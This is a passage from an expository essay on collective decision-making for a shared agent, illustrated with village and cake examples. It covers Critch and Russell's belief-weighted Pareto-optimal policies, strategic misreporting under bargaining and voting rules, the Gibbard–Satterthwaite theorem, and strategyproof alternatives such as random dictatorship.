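1. The agent can draw lots among policies at the start, so the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a convex set. A pair lies on the outer edge of this set, where nobody can improve on it for both people, exactly when it maximises some weighted sum.
2. Now imagine that someone secretly tosses a coin at the start, which lands heads with probability w₁. If it lands heads, the world follows the first person's model and the agent's payoff is that person's utility. If it lands tails, the second person's model and utility apply. A policy's expected payoff in this mixture of the two models is the weighted sum from the first step. The Pareto-optimal policies are therefore the best policies for a single decision maker who faces the mixture.
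3. This decision maker learns about the coin from what happens. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads after some observations is proportional to w₁ times the probability that the first model gave them. Using these probabilities to choose the best action at each step gives the formula.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake changes their weights to 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1, which become 0.9 and 0.1 after scaling to sum to 1.

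| | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Whole cake to Alice | Half each | Whole cake to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the robot looks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| After a red cake | 0.9 | 0.1 | 27 | 20 | 3 |
| After a green cake | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3 | 20 | 27 |

Not every disagreement leads to a bet. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure, giving Alice the whole red cake would score 0.6 × 30 = 18, so the robot would cut the cake in half whatever its colour.

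The same formula produces the village's bet on rain, which chooses Fence if it rains on the feast day and Clear if it doesn't. Suppose Ada and Cora start with equal weights, and the weather doesn't change how either values the actions. Ada gave rain a probability of 0.8 and Cora gave it 0.3, so after rain Fence scores 0.8 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 83, against 61 for Thin and 30 for Clear. They gave a dry day probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7, so after a dry day Clear scores 70, against 59 for Thin and 27 for Fence. Both women prefer this policy to choosing Thin whatever the weather, because Ada expects 80 instead of 50 and Cora expects 73 instead of 70.

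If the two women score whole policies, they get this result without telling anyone their probabilities, because their scores already include them. But over many years there are too many policies to score. A steward who instead makes each decision as it comes up has to know the probabilities everyone gave to the observations.

### What an unusual belief costs Ada

A person's weight changes only because of the probabilities they gave to observations. If two people's models predict the same observations equally well, their relative influence stays the same, however different the models' hidden variables are.

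In the diviner example, Ada and Cora again start with equal weights. Ada believes the rods cross exactly when the ancestors object to thinning, while Cora believes they cross by chance one time in four. The effect of the rods on Ada's weight therefore depends on how likely she thinks an objection is.

| Ada's probability that the ancestors object | Her weight if the rods cross | Her weight if they don't |
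|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 |

If Ada gives an objection a probability of 0.25, she and Cora give crossed rods the same probability, so she loses no influence by believing in the ancestors. The rods still affect the decision, because if they cross, Ada becomes certain that the ancestors object, and the steward uses her new, lower score for Thin. If Ada is instead certain of an objection beforehand and the rods don't cross, she loses all her influence permanently, because no later success can raise a weight of zero.

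Ada also loses nothing by making predictions about actions that the village never takes. If she predicts that clearing the grove would bring ten years of drought, the steward can test this only by clearing it, so her warning goes untested as long as the village heeds it.

Small errors about ordinary things can reduce a person's weight more. Suppose Ada expects a good harvest one year in two, while Cora expects one four years in five and is right. If eight of the first ten harvests are good, Ada's weight falls from 50% to 13%. After twenty years with sixteen good harvests, it is 2%.

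Economists had already found this pattern in markets where people can trade claims on any future event. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, only people's beliefs and how heavily they discount the future determine whose consumption eventually vanishes. Among people who learn by Bayes' rule and whose models allow for the truth, the outcome depends partly on how many unknown parameters each person's model has.

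Ben begins by treating every possible rate of good harvests as equally likely and learns from each harvest. If he and Cora start with equal weights, his weight falls to 23% after ten years with eight good harvests, and to 9% after a hundred years with eighty. By then the two expect almost the same harvests, but Ben never recovers the influence he lost while he was learning. Someone whose world model has many hidden variables can lose influence in the same way, if the extra variables make the model's early predictions vaguer.

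### Is it fair that poor predictors lose their say?

Ada's weight applies to everything she cares about. If she misjudges the harvests, the steward also gives less weight to her concern for the ancestors, although the harvests have no bearing on how much the ancestors matter to her. Her own scores already take the new evidence into account, so the reduction in her weight is in addition to any change in her views.

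Critch's defence is that both sides want such a policy when they choose it. If they could still make a bet that both find attractive, their policy is not Pareto optimal. If Ada insisted on a fixed weight, she would be turning down a bet she expected to benefit from.

But Alice and Bob expect to benefit only because they disagree about the odds, as the two gentlemen did before their duel. If the true probability of a red cake is q, the bet is worth 30q to Alice and 30(1 − q) to Bob. These add up to 30, while two halves add up to 40. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, prove a similar general result for traders who dislike risk. If two traders disagree about the probability of some course of events, an allocation that leaves both with something and is Pareto optimal by their own beliefs cannot be Pareto optimal by the true probabilities, whatever those are.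 They conclude that Pareto optimality by people's own beliefs is the wrong standard unless everyone has the same beliefs.

Banning bets doesn't help everyone either. Cutting the cake in half is better for both Alice and Bob only if q is between 1/3 and 2/3. If q is 0.9, Alice was right, and the ban leaves her 7 points worse off. In a similar example from Blume and colleagues, there are two possible states, and one trader gives the first a probability of 0.6 while the other gives it 0.4. An even split is better for both than their trades only if the true probability is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Since nobody knows the true probabilities, Blume and colleagues use simulations to find how wide a range of probabilities would make a given restriction on trade the better choice.

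Critch also considers taking the imaginary coin in the proof literally. Whichever of Ada and Cora is right about how the world works would also be the one whose wishes the village ought to serve, so evidence about the world would also be evidence about whose values are right. Critch calls this reading unnatural, but suggests it might explain why some people feel they can answer moral questions by observing the world.

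The reading has some appeal if Ada's forecasts and her values have the same source. If she wants to honour the ancestors because they send rain, and the rain fails, her neighbours have a reason to take that wish less seriously. They have no such reason if she misjudged the price of timber, but the formula treats both mistakes the same way.

The village could keep some matters out of the bets, for example by promising never to fell the oldest trees, whatever the steward observes. This would give up some of the gains people expect from betting, but Ada could then make a poor forecast without losing what she cares about most. A reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that published a later paper on the theorem in 2018, similarly doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, because they often prefer a fairer policy to a Pareto-optimal one that favours someone else.

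### Whether the losers will uphold the policy

Once Bob has seen a red cake, he would rather cut it in half, but Alice would not, so they will never both want to change the policy. Bob may still be able to obstruct the policy, however, and Critch and Russell acknowledge that the gains depend on people upholding the contract after it has settled their bets.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) restates the theorem and demonstrates the effect with a simple agent that moves around a grid on behalf of two owners. The first owner wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move works as intended. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the grid is slippery, so that one move in five goes astray.

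In a grid where every move worked, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Such a run had a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, under the second owner's model and 1 under the first owner's. In a slippery grid, the agent's first move failed. The first owner had considered this impossible, so their weight fell to zero at once and the agent went to goal 2.

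Desai and colleagues then estimated the losing owner's expectations by running 100 simulations from each position under that owner's beliefs. The second owner stayed optimistic until the agent turned, because in a slippery grid a move would probably have failed soon and settled the matter in the second owner's favour. After the turn, this owner's expectations fell sharply. The first owner lost hope after a single move. An owner who could withdraw would be most tempted to do so at these moments.

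The experiment illustrates the theorem in one very small environment, where the agent can always see its own position. The NIPS reviewers asked for richer tests. One also objected to the name because the agent plans with models it receives in advance and does not learn from rewards.

If people can walk away, a policy has to keep giving them a reason to stay. In *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns under Limited Enforceability*, Beker and Espino (2015) study markets in which everyone can go back to living on their own income at any time. They look for the best allocations that never make anyone want to leave. In their main case, one trader has correct beliefs and the other is permanently too pessimistic about how long good times last. The pessimist's consumption would shrink towards zero if people had to keep all their promises, but it stays above a positive minimum if they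 can leave.

The same kind of limit would reduce the stakes for Alice and Bob without removing the bet. Suppose the loser can spoil the arrangement and take an eighth of the cake. The robot can prevent this by giving the loser an eighth from the start. If the value of cake rises linearly between the amounts already valued, an eighth is worth 5 and the other seven eighths are worth 27.5. Each then expects 0.9 × 27.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 25.25, which is less than 27 but more than 20. If the loser could insist on half, the robot would have to split the cake evenly, and no bet would be possible.

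### Renegotiating at every step

Alice and Bob could instead wait to bargain until they have seen the cake. If the default is no cake, they then split it in half under Nash's rule, because the product of their gains is 20 × 20 = 400 for two halves and zero if one person gets everything. If they apply the same rule to whole policies before seeing the cake, they choose the bet, whose product is 27 × 27 = 729. Before seeing the cake, each expects 7 fewer points from waiting than from the bet.

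In the grove, if Ada and Cora added their scores with equal weights after the feast day, they would choose Thin whatever the weather had been. Ada would give up the 30 points she expected from the bet on rain, and Cora would give up 3.

Renegotiation does have practical advantages. The village doesn't have to hold anyone to a lost bet, and nobody's influence depends on their forecasting record. The steward needs only everyone's current scores, which already reflect what each person has learned.

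It is also the only option when something happens that nobody thought possible. If every model assigned an observation a probability of zero, every term in the formula is zero, and the theorem permits any action. A village whose members keep discovering new possibilities might therefore fix its policy for only a few years at a time and restore the original weights at the end of each term. People could still bet on next year's harvest, but nobody would permanently lose their influence after a run of bad forecasts.

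### Knowing that others disagree

The theorem assumes that people know one another's beliefs and still disagree. This is a strong assumption for Alice and Bob, because Bob's confidence that the cake is green should make Alice wonder what he knows. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start from the same prior probabilities cannot have common knowledge that they now disagree about the probability of an event. Rational people can persist in such a disagreement only if they started with different priors.

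Blume and colleagues say that economists often follow Aumann in assuming common beliefs. They think the argument for this assumption is misplaced in large anonymous markets, where a trader may not know who is on the other side of a deal. The argument has more force among villagers, who know whom they are dealing with.

If the assumption fails, the policy can reward people for withholding evidence. Suppose Bob is confident only because he saw the baker mixing green icing. If Alice had known this, she would have changed her mind and refused the bet. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for such information. He also proposes that each person could state how their beliefs would depend on the other's. They could then look for a pair of beliefs that fits both statements, though there may be several such pairs.

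People may also lack exact probabilities, as the NIPS reviewers pointed out. If Ada and Cora had only their ranges for rain, 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.6, and started with equal weights, Ada's weight after rain could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.73. The theorem doesn't determine which value is right. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* allows for such ranges, and shows that a group must build its beliefs from every combination of its members' priors if it is to respect certain agreements. But its example is a single choice, so it doesn't settle how influence should change as observations come in.

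The assumption that disagreement will last is most plausible for hidden variables. Ada and Cora can talk about the ancestors for years without either having evidence the other would accept. But if they expect the same observations, this disagreement never changes their weights. Disagreements about rain, harvests and the colour of cakes do change the weights, but before choosing a policy, people can often settle or narrow these disagreements by sharing what they have seen.

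## How a person gains by misreporting

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt speak of moral theories as bargaining only in a metaphorical sense, so the theories can't lie to each other. But a villager can misreport how much an action is worth and how much they would mind ending up with the default. If the village adopts a policy for several years, a villager can also misreport how likely they think each observation is.

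### A small lie under Nash bargaining

Ada scores Fence at 100, Thin at 50 and Leave, the default, at 40. Suppose she claims that Thin is worth only 41 to her. She still ranks the actions in the same order, but if the village fences with probability p and thins otherwise, her reported gain is now 1 + 59p instead of 10 + 50p. Nash's rule therefore maximises

(1 + 59p)(70 − 40p)(50 − 60p),

which is largest at p ≈ 0.345. A bolder lie is to claim that Leave is worth 70 to her, as if she would rather carry on as before than thin the grove.

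| What Ada reports | Chance of Fence | Ada's true score | Ben's | Cora's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.23 | 61.6 | 90.8 | 56.1 |
| Thin is worth 41 | 0.35 | 67.3 | 86.2 | 49.3 |
| Leave is worth 70 | 0.60 | 79.8 | 76.1 | 34.2 |

The lies work because a product responds to proportional changes. Under the honest agreement, one more percentage point of Fence raises Ada's true gain of 21.6 by 0.5, or about 2.3%. If she claims that Thin is worth 41, the same percentage point seems to raise a gain of 14.6 by 0.59, or about 4%, so the rule gives her more of it. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that when two people divide something and one of them is replaced, the newcomer gets a larger share than the person replaced exactly when, at the old agreement, a little more would raise the newcomer's gain by a larger proportion.

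### A lie in a Borda vote

In the Borda count, Ada can help Fence by ranking its main rival, Thin, last. Her honest ranking is Fence, Thin, Leave, Clear. If she reports Fence, Leave, Clear, Thin, then Thin loses the two points she would have given it.

| | Fence | Thin | Clear | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Ada ranks Thin last | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Ada ranks Thin last, and Cora ranks Thin first | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

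If the village breaks the tie between Fence and Thin by a fair draw, Ada expects 75 instead of 50. Ben can't restore Thin's lead. He already ranks it first, and if he moved another action into second place instead of Fence, that action would tie with Thin or beat it. Cora can restore Thin's lead by ranking it above Clear, her real favourite. She then gets 70 instead of the 40 she would expect from the draw, so her best reply to Ada's misreport is to misreport too.

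Ada has a similar opportunity under range voting. If she scores Thin at 0 instead of 50, its total falls from 220 to 170, the same as Fence's.

### A bluff in a vote trade

A delegate who trades votes can gain by pretending to care about an issue. Suppose the village also has to choose a market day. Cora strongly prefers Saturday, Ada slightly prefers it and Ben wants Monday, so Saturday would win by two votes to one. Ada's delegate announces that the ancestors object to Saturday markets, then offers to vote for Saturday anyway if Cora's delegate votes to send the path round the grove.

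Cora scores the path through the grove only 5 points higher than the path round it, so she accepts the trade. Ada gains 80 points from the path and also gets the market day she already wanted. Cora gives up 5 points in exchange for a vote that Ada, had she been honest, would have cast without a trade.

If Cora refuses, Ada must either vote for Monday, which she likes less, or reveal that she was bluffing. But Cora would need to be confident to refuse, because she can't work out what the ancestors would think of a Saturday market.

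### What bargaining theory says about feigning

Economists have studied such lies mainly in cases where people divide goods. Risk-averse people prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Their utility curve is concave, so each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that under both Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, a person does better against a more risk-averse opponent. A person can therefore get a larger share by pretending to be less risk averse than they are.

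Ada's first lie follows this advice. According to her honest scores, she is indifferent between Thin and a gamble that gives Fence with probability 1/6 and Leave otherwise. When she lowers her score for Thin to 41, that probability falls to 1/60, so she appears to prefer gambling on Fence to accepting the compromise, Thin, at almost any odds.

*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) analyzes what happens when both sides misreport. Two people divide a single good. Everyone knows that each wants more of it, so each person can misreport only the shape of their utility curve, and the curve they report must be concave or straight. Each person's best report is a straight line, whatever the other reports. When both report straight lines, Nash's rule divides the good equally.

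*Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) gives an example in which two people divide a bundle of goods. The first values a fraction x of the bundle at √x, and the second values a fraction x at x. If both are honest, Nash's rule gives the first person the share x that maximises √x × (1 − x), which is 1/3. If the first person also claims to value a fraction x at x, each gets half. The second person cannot retaliate, because their honest report is already linear. The more risk-averse person gains here only because they had more room to misreport.

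Gómez sees no reason why somebody willing to lie would report only concave curves. If people can also pretend to love risk, no report is best against everything the other person might say. Instead, there are many Nash equilibria, pairs of reports in which each is a best reply to the other. In the example, the first person can end up with anything from 1/4 to 1/2, and whoever commits to a report first has the advantage. If the two claims are too greedy to be compatible, a coin toss decides who gets everything. This version is closer to the grove, because Ada's scores don't measure amounts of a single good, so the village could not require them to be concave.

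Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, lets two people divide several goods and lie about which goods they prefer as well as about their attitudes to risk. Each person reports a concave, increasing utility function and a preferred way to break ties. Sobel compares the results with a market in which both people start with the same income and neither can buy more of a good than exists. For a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, every allocation that this market could produce under people's true preferences is also the result of some Nash equilibrium of the lying game.

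In these equilibria, both people claim to value the goods exactly in proportion to their market prices. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, explains that each person's claim then prevents the other from getting anything they could not have afforded in the market. So lying need not lead to a bad result, although other equilibria may exist. People still have a motive to lie when a group rescales everyone's utilities to the same range and adds them up. Sobel, in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, finds the same market allocations among the equilibria of this method.

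Kıbrıs also considers people who bargain over how much of a public good to produce and who pays for it. This resembles the grove, since everyone has to live with the same result. Some equilibria are again attractive, but Kıbrıs uses an artificial bargaining rule to construct one in which people's lies lead to an outcome that is not Pareto optimal.

### When it pays to seem cautious

The advice to feign a taste for risk applies to agreements that leave nobody worse off than the default. The village's lottery could leave Cora worse off, because she scores 10 if it picks Fence and 20 without an agreement. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, show that risk aversion can be an advantage in such cases, because the others have to compensate a cautious person for that risk.

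Cora can exploit this by exaggerating her dread of a fence. If she scores Fence at 0 instead of 10, the probability of Fence falls from 0.23 to 0.19 and her true expected score rises from 56.1 to 58.5. Cora therefore gains by seeming timid, unlike Ada, who gains by seeming bold. This matters for action-level schemes because real actions usually have uncertain results, and many agreements could leave somebody worse off than before.

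Being bolder does not always help a bargainer, for other reasons too. Rausser and Simon show that somebody can be more cautious than another person about nearly every gamble and still bargain harder against every opponent, because what matters is how people feel about gambles that might end in no agreement or a very poor one. The theory also assumes that people maximise expected utility. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, study a rival theory in which people's attitude to risk depends on how they weigh probabilities. In that theory, a person who likes risk gets a lower payoff if they become fonder of it. Osborne finds that when bargainers are unsure about each other, somebody may want to seem more risk averse than they are.

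### Lies about predictions

If a policy gives more weight to people whose models predict well, people can also lie about their predictions. Suppose Alice is 90% sure the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green. With honest reports and equal starting weights, the robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right, and each expects a utility of 27.

Suppose Alice claims to have no idea and gives each colour 50%. If the cake is red, her weight is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83, so she still gets all of it. If it is green, her weight is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 0.36, which is just above the one-third she needs for the robot to cut the cake in half. Under her real beliefs, she now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29. Bob can do the same.

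| Expected by Alice, Bob | Bob is honest | Bob says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice says 50% | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

Each person does better by feigning ignorance, whatever the other does. If both feign ignorance, the robot cuts the cake in half whatever its colour, and they lose the bet they both wanted. Critch and Russell's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that people already know one another's beliefs.

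### Why nobody can audit a score

Suppose Ben suspects that Ada's 41 for Thin is false and asks her to explain it. She can say that she gives the ancestors a 0.41 chance of staying if the village thins the trees. Or she can claim a 0.5 chance and say that the ancestors would be unhappy in a thinned grove, so their staying would be worth only 82. She can adjust either the probability or the utility to get the number she wants.

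More information about her choices would not separate the two, just as the village's choices about honey did not reveal its probability of rain. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, considers an event to which a person gives probability μ, with utility u₁ if it happens and u₀ if it doesn't. For any other probability m between 0 and 1, the utilities

(μ / m) × u₁ and ((1 − μ) / (1 − m)) × u₀

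give every act the same expected utility as before, so they lead to the same choices.

Rewarding people for accurate predictions does not ensure honest reports if they have a stake in the event. Suppose the village asks Ada how likely a good harvest is and offers her a chance of winning a sack of grain. If she reports probability r, her chance of winning is 1 − (1 − r)² after a good harvest and 1 − r² after a bad one. If she values the grain equally in both cases, she does best by reporting her true estimate. But if her true estimate is 1/2 and the grain would be worth twice as much to her after a bad harvest, she does best by reporting 1/3.

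Tsakas proposes a way to detect such misreports without measuring the true belief. It requires something that would make the event more likely, such as repairing an irrigation channel. After Ada has reported her probability, the village lets her choose between two fair coin tosses:

- Heads brings both the grain and the repair, and tails brings neither.
- Heads brings only the grain, and tails brings only the repair.

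Ada prefers the second toss, because grain is worth less to her when the harvest is likely to be good. According to Tsakas's theorem, this means her reported probability was too low. Her report would have been too high if she had preferred the first toss, and truthful if she had been indifferent.

The village can use this test for harvests because everyone can see how they turn out. It cannot set up a prize that depends on whether the ancestors stayed, because nobody could find out whether Ada had won.

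Ada's score affects what she should choose, even if nobody can tell which beliefs lie behind it. If Thin were really worth 41 to her, she would prefer a draw worth 46, which gives Fence with probability 0.1 and Leave otherwise. With her true score of 50, she would prefer Thin. But she has a reason to choose honestly only if her choice decides what happens to the grove, and Ben and Cora have little reason to allow that. If the question is hypothetical, she can answer as if Thin were worth 41.

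Her neighbours can't easily infer the truth from past agreements either. In *Learning From a Piece of Pie*, Chiappori, Donni and Komunjer (2011) study what an outsider can learn from watching two people divide things of known size. If the outsider knows neither their utilities nor how each values having no agreement, any Pareto-efficient pattern of divisions is consistent with Nash bargaining. The outsider can learn more by making extra assumptions, for example that the amount being divided does not affect the default and that some observable circumstance matters to only one of the two. This might work for yearly wage negotiations, but the village has one grove and will probably decide its future only once.

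### Lies about beliefs under separate pooling

Under separate pooling, Ada has to state her probabilities, so her neighbours can question them. But a lie about a probability affects how the group calculates everyone's utilities, not just her own.

Suppose the village gives everyone equal weight, and Ada claims to be certain that thinning would drive out the ancestors, kill every species in the grove and earn nothing, and that a fence would protect every species. Averaging these claims with her neighbours' beliefs reduces what Thin contributes for Ben and for Cora by a third.

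| | Ada's part | Ben's part | Cora's part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence, honest reports | 33 | 60 | 10 | 103 |
| Thin, honest reports | 17 | 100 | 70 | 187 |
| Fence, Ada's false forecasts | 33 | 73 | 10 | 117 |
| Thin, Ada's false forecasts | 0 | 67 | 47 | 113 |

Fence now wins outright. In a range vote, lowering her score for Thin to 0 would only produce a tie. If she had lied only about the ancestors, Thin would still have won 170 to 103. Separate pooling therefore limits what she can gain from a claim that nobody can check, but lets her gain more from claims about birds and timber.

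Ben and Cora can challenge those claims, for example by inspecting another village's thinned grove. Without such evidence, they would have to decide whether Ada believes her forecasts. Tsakas points out that when Democrats and Republicans predict different election winners, they may really disagree or just be exaggerating in favour of their own party. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) concludes that the usual way of inferring beliefs from choices is reasonable only when one is confident that the person has no stake in the event. The villagers all have a stake in what happens to the grove, so a small reward for accuracy would do little to keep them honest.

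### When a lie backfires

A person who overstates the default's value to her, hoping for a better agreement, can end up with no agreement. No lottery can give Ada more than 91.7 without leaving Cora worse off than under Leave. If Ada claims that Leave is worth 95 to her, no lottery seems acceptable to both women, and the village carries on as before. Ada then gets 40 instead of the 61.6 she would have got by reporting honestly.

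A more modest lie can have the same result if Ada misjudges Cora. Suppose Ada claims that Leave is worth 70, without knowing whether Cora has the grazing offer that raises her own score for Leave to 50. If Cora has the offer, no lottery will satisfy both of them, and Ada will get 40 instead of the 52.3 she would have got by being honest. If Cora has no offer, the lie raises Ada's score from 61.6 to 79.8. The lie is worth the risk unless Ada thinks the chance of an offer is above about 60%.

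Cora could also invent the offer. In that case, the women's true expected scores are as follows.

| True scores of Ada, Cora | Cora reports Leave at 20, the truth | Cora reports Leave at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ada reports Leave at 40, the truth | 61.6, 56.1 | 52.3, 67.2 |
| Ada reports Leave at 70 | 79.8, 34.2 | 40, 20 |

Each woman gains by lying if the other is honest, and each does better to tell the truth if she knows that the other will lie. Each therefore wants to be the first to make a claim she can't take back. If both make their claims at once, they may lose the agreement. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) models the same danger. Two people each choose how tough to be, and being tougher always makes a breakdown more likely. They split the surplus equally unless one is more risk averse and settles for less.

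Exaggeration can also leave everyone worse off in a vote, which has no default to fall back on. Suppose Ada ranks Thin last in the Borda count, and Ben, expecting this, reports Thin, Leave, Clear, Fence. Fence falls to 3 points, while Thin, Clear and Leave tie on 5. A fair draw among the three gives Ada an expected 30, Ben 43 and Cora 63. If everyone had been honest, Thin would have won, giving them 50, 100 and 70.

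People may exaggerate even when they have nothing to gain from it. Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, had pairs of people bargain by bidding at the same time, with a bonus if they settled. When the bonus was large enough, each person did best by bidding truthfully, whatever the other did, but people kept shading their bids.

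## Rules that limit the gain from misreporting

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Such a rule would suit the village because Ada could report honestly without guessing how Cora sees the world or what she will claim. But few rules are strategyproof, and the main one that treats everybody equally leaves the decision to chance. Other remedies weaken the motive to misreport but don't remove it.

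### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that voting rules without chance are almost never strategyproof. Suppose a rule meets these conditions:

- It takes in everyone's ranking of the actions and accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- It always picks a single action and never uses chance.
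- At least three actions can win, depending on the rankings.
- It is strategyproof.

Then one person is a dictator, and the rule always picks that person's favourite among the actions that can win.

Two people, Ada and Cora, use a rule to choose among three actions, Fence, Thin and Clear. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) explains that a strategyproof rule that can pick every action is also unanimous and monotonic. Unanimous means that it picks any action that everyone ranks first. Monotonic means that a winning action still wins if people change their rankings without moving anything above it. An action therefore cannot win if both women prefer some other action to it. If Thin won when both preferred Fence, for example, they could both move Fence to the top of their rankings and Thin would still win by monotonicity, which would violate unanimity.

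1. Let Ada rank Fence first, Clear second and Thin third, and let Cora rank Clear first, Fence second and Thin third. Thin can't win, because both prefer Fence to it. Suppose the rule picks Fence.
2. Now let Cora move Fence to the bottom of her ranking. Thin still can't win, because both prefer Clear to it. Clear can't win either, or Cora would have gained by reporting this ranking in step 1. So Fence wins although Cora ranks it last. By monotonicity, Fence wins whenever Ada ranks it first.
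3. The same argument works for any two actions x and y: either Ada can force x or Cora can force y. But Cora can't force Thin or Clear, because Ada could force Fence at the same time. Pairing Clear with Thin therefore shows that Ada can force Clear, and pairing Thin with Clear shows that she can force Thin.

Ada is therefore a dictator. If the rule had picked Clear in step 1, Cora would have been the dictator. The third step requires a third action, so the argument doesn't apply when there are only two, and in that case ordinary majority voting is strategyproof. The proof for larger groups is longer.

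One way to prevent gains from misreporting is to restrict the rankings that people may report. Suppose the village has to decide how many trees to fell, and each villager has an ideal number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it. Choosing the median of the reported ideals is then strategyproof. If Ada's ideal is 0, Ben's is 30 and Cora's is 100, Ada can't pull the result below 30, because her ideal is already below it. But Ada might believe that the ancestors would accept either an untouched grove or one great felling with the proper rites, and nothing in between. The restriction would exclude this ranking, and though Cora may find it odd, she can't show that Ada doesn't hold it.

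### Rules that use chance or scores

Gibbard returned to the problem in 1977 and allowed rules to choose by lottery. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) states his result that a strategyproof rule based on rankings must be a random draw among unilateral rules, where only one person's ranking matters, and duple rules, where only two actions can ever win. If the rule must also be Pareto efficient, it must be a random draw among dictators. The equal version of random dictatorship gives everyone the same chance of being drawn.

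The village could use duple rules by drawing two of its four actions at random and holding a majority vote between them. Thin would win with probability 1/2, Fence with probability 1/3 and Leave with probability 1/6. Nobody could gain by lying, but the village would sometimes choose Leave even though everyone prefers Thin to Leave.

Majority voting does better if the village can be sure that some action will beat every other. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, 2023) shows that choosing this action, the Condorcet winner, is then strategyproof for an odd number of voters. Ada can't make Fence beat Thin, because she already votes for Fence in that contest. But there must also be a Condorcet winner when someone misreports. If Ada ranks Thin last, Clear beats Thin, Thin beats Fence and Fence beats Clear, so there is none. If the village then chose Fence,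 Ada would gain by lying. The paper also shows that when the allowed sets of rankings are wider and sufficiently connected, only random dictatorships remain strategyproof.

Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that strategyproof rules are still very limited when people submit scores, which contain more information than rankings. If there are at least three actions, and the rule must choose any action that everyone likes best, it has to be a random dictatorship. According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), Hylland and a later author found that when people may be indifferent between actions, the only reasonable strategyproof rules are weak random dictatorships, which still choose one of the favourites of a randomly drawn person.

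*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg's principle that a rule is strategyproof exactly when each person gets their favourite item from a menu determined by the other people's reports. Suppose the village draws one villager and offers them a choice between Thin and a lottery that gives Fence with probability 0.7 and Clear otherwise. If Ada is drawn, she compares the lottery, worth 70 to her, with Thin, worth 50, so her choice depends on how strongly she feels about the options. But if all three villagers liked Fence best, the village would have to choose it for certain, so Fence must be on the menu of whoever is drawn. Ada then takes Fence, and her score for Thin no longer matters. Hylland's theorem shows that more elaborate rules can't avoid this.

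If the rule doesn't have to choose a unanimous favourite, other strategyproof rules exist. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that listing them explicitly is a long-standing open problem.

### What random dictatorship costs the grove

Random dictatorship needs only each person's favourite action. It doesn't require a common prior or a comparison between people's scales. Adding near-duplicates of an action doesn't affect anyone's chance of being drawn. But the rule never picks a compromise that is nobody's favourite.

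| | Ada | Ben | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship: Fence, Thin and Clear with equal chances | 50 | 53.3 | 60 |
| Majority vote on a random pair | 65 | 75 | 41.7 |
| Fence with probability 0.1, Thin with probability 0.9 | 55 | 96 | 64 |

All three villagers prefer the lottery from their delegates' deal to random dictatorship. So Pareto efficiency in Gibbard's theorem means only that each action random dictatorship may pick is efficient. Another lottery can still be better for everyone before the draw.

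The loss from random dictatorship can grow with the size of the group. Suppose each of 100 villagers has a different favourite option, worth 100 to that villager and 0 to the others, and all of them score one compromise at 99. Random dictatorship gives each villager an expected score of 1, while the compromise would give each of them 99.

The village can't switch to a better lottery after the reports come in, because people would misreport to influence which lottery it chose. For example, if the village made random dictatorship the default for Nash's rule, Ada could raise the probability of Fence from 0.08 to 0.11 by lowering her reported score for Thin from 50 to 45.

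### Withholding part of each person's share

Another approach keeps Nash's rule but reduces each person's share according to their influence on others. *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012) develops it for goods divisible into shares of any size. Its partial allocation mechanism has three steps when everyone has equal weight.

1. Find the division x that maximises the product of everyone's reported values.
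2. For each person i, find the division x₋ᵢ that would maximise the product for the others if i were absent.
3. Give person i only a fraction fᵢ of their share in x and discard the rest, where fᵢ is the product of the other people's values in x, divided by the product of their values in x₋ᵢ.

The more a person's presence costs the others, the smaller the fraction that person keeps. If Ada's share in x is worth v to her, she ends up with

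v × (product of the others' values in x) / (product of the others' values in x₋ᵢ).

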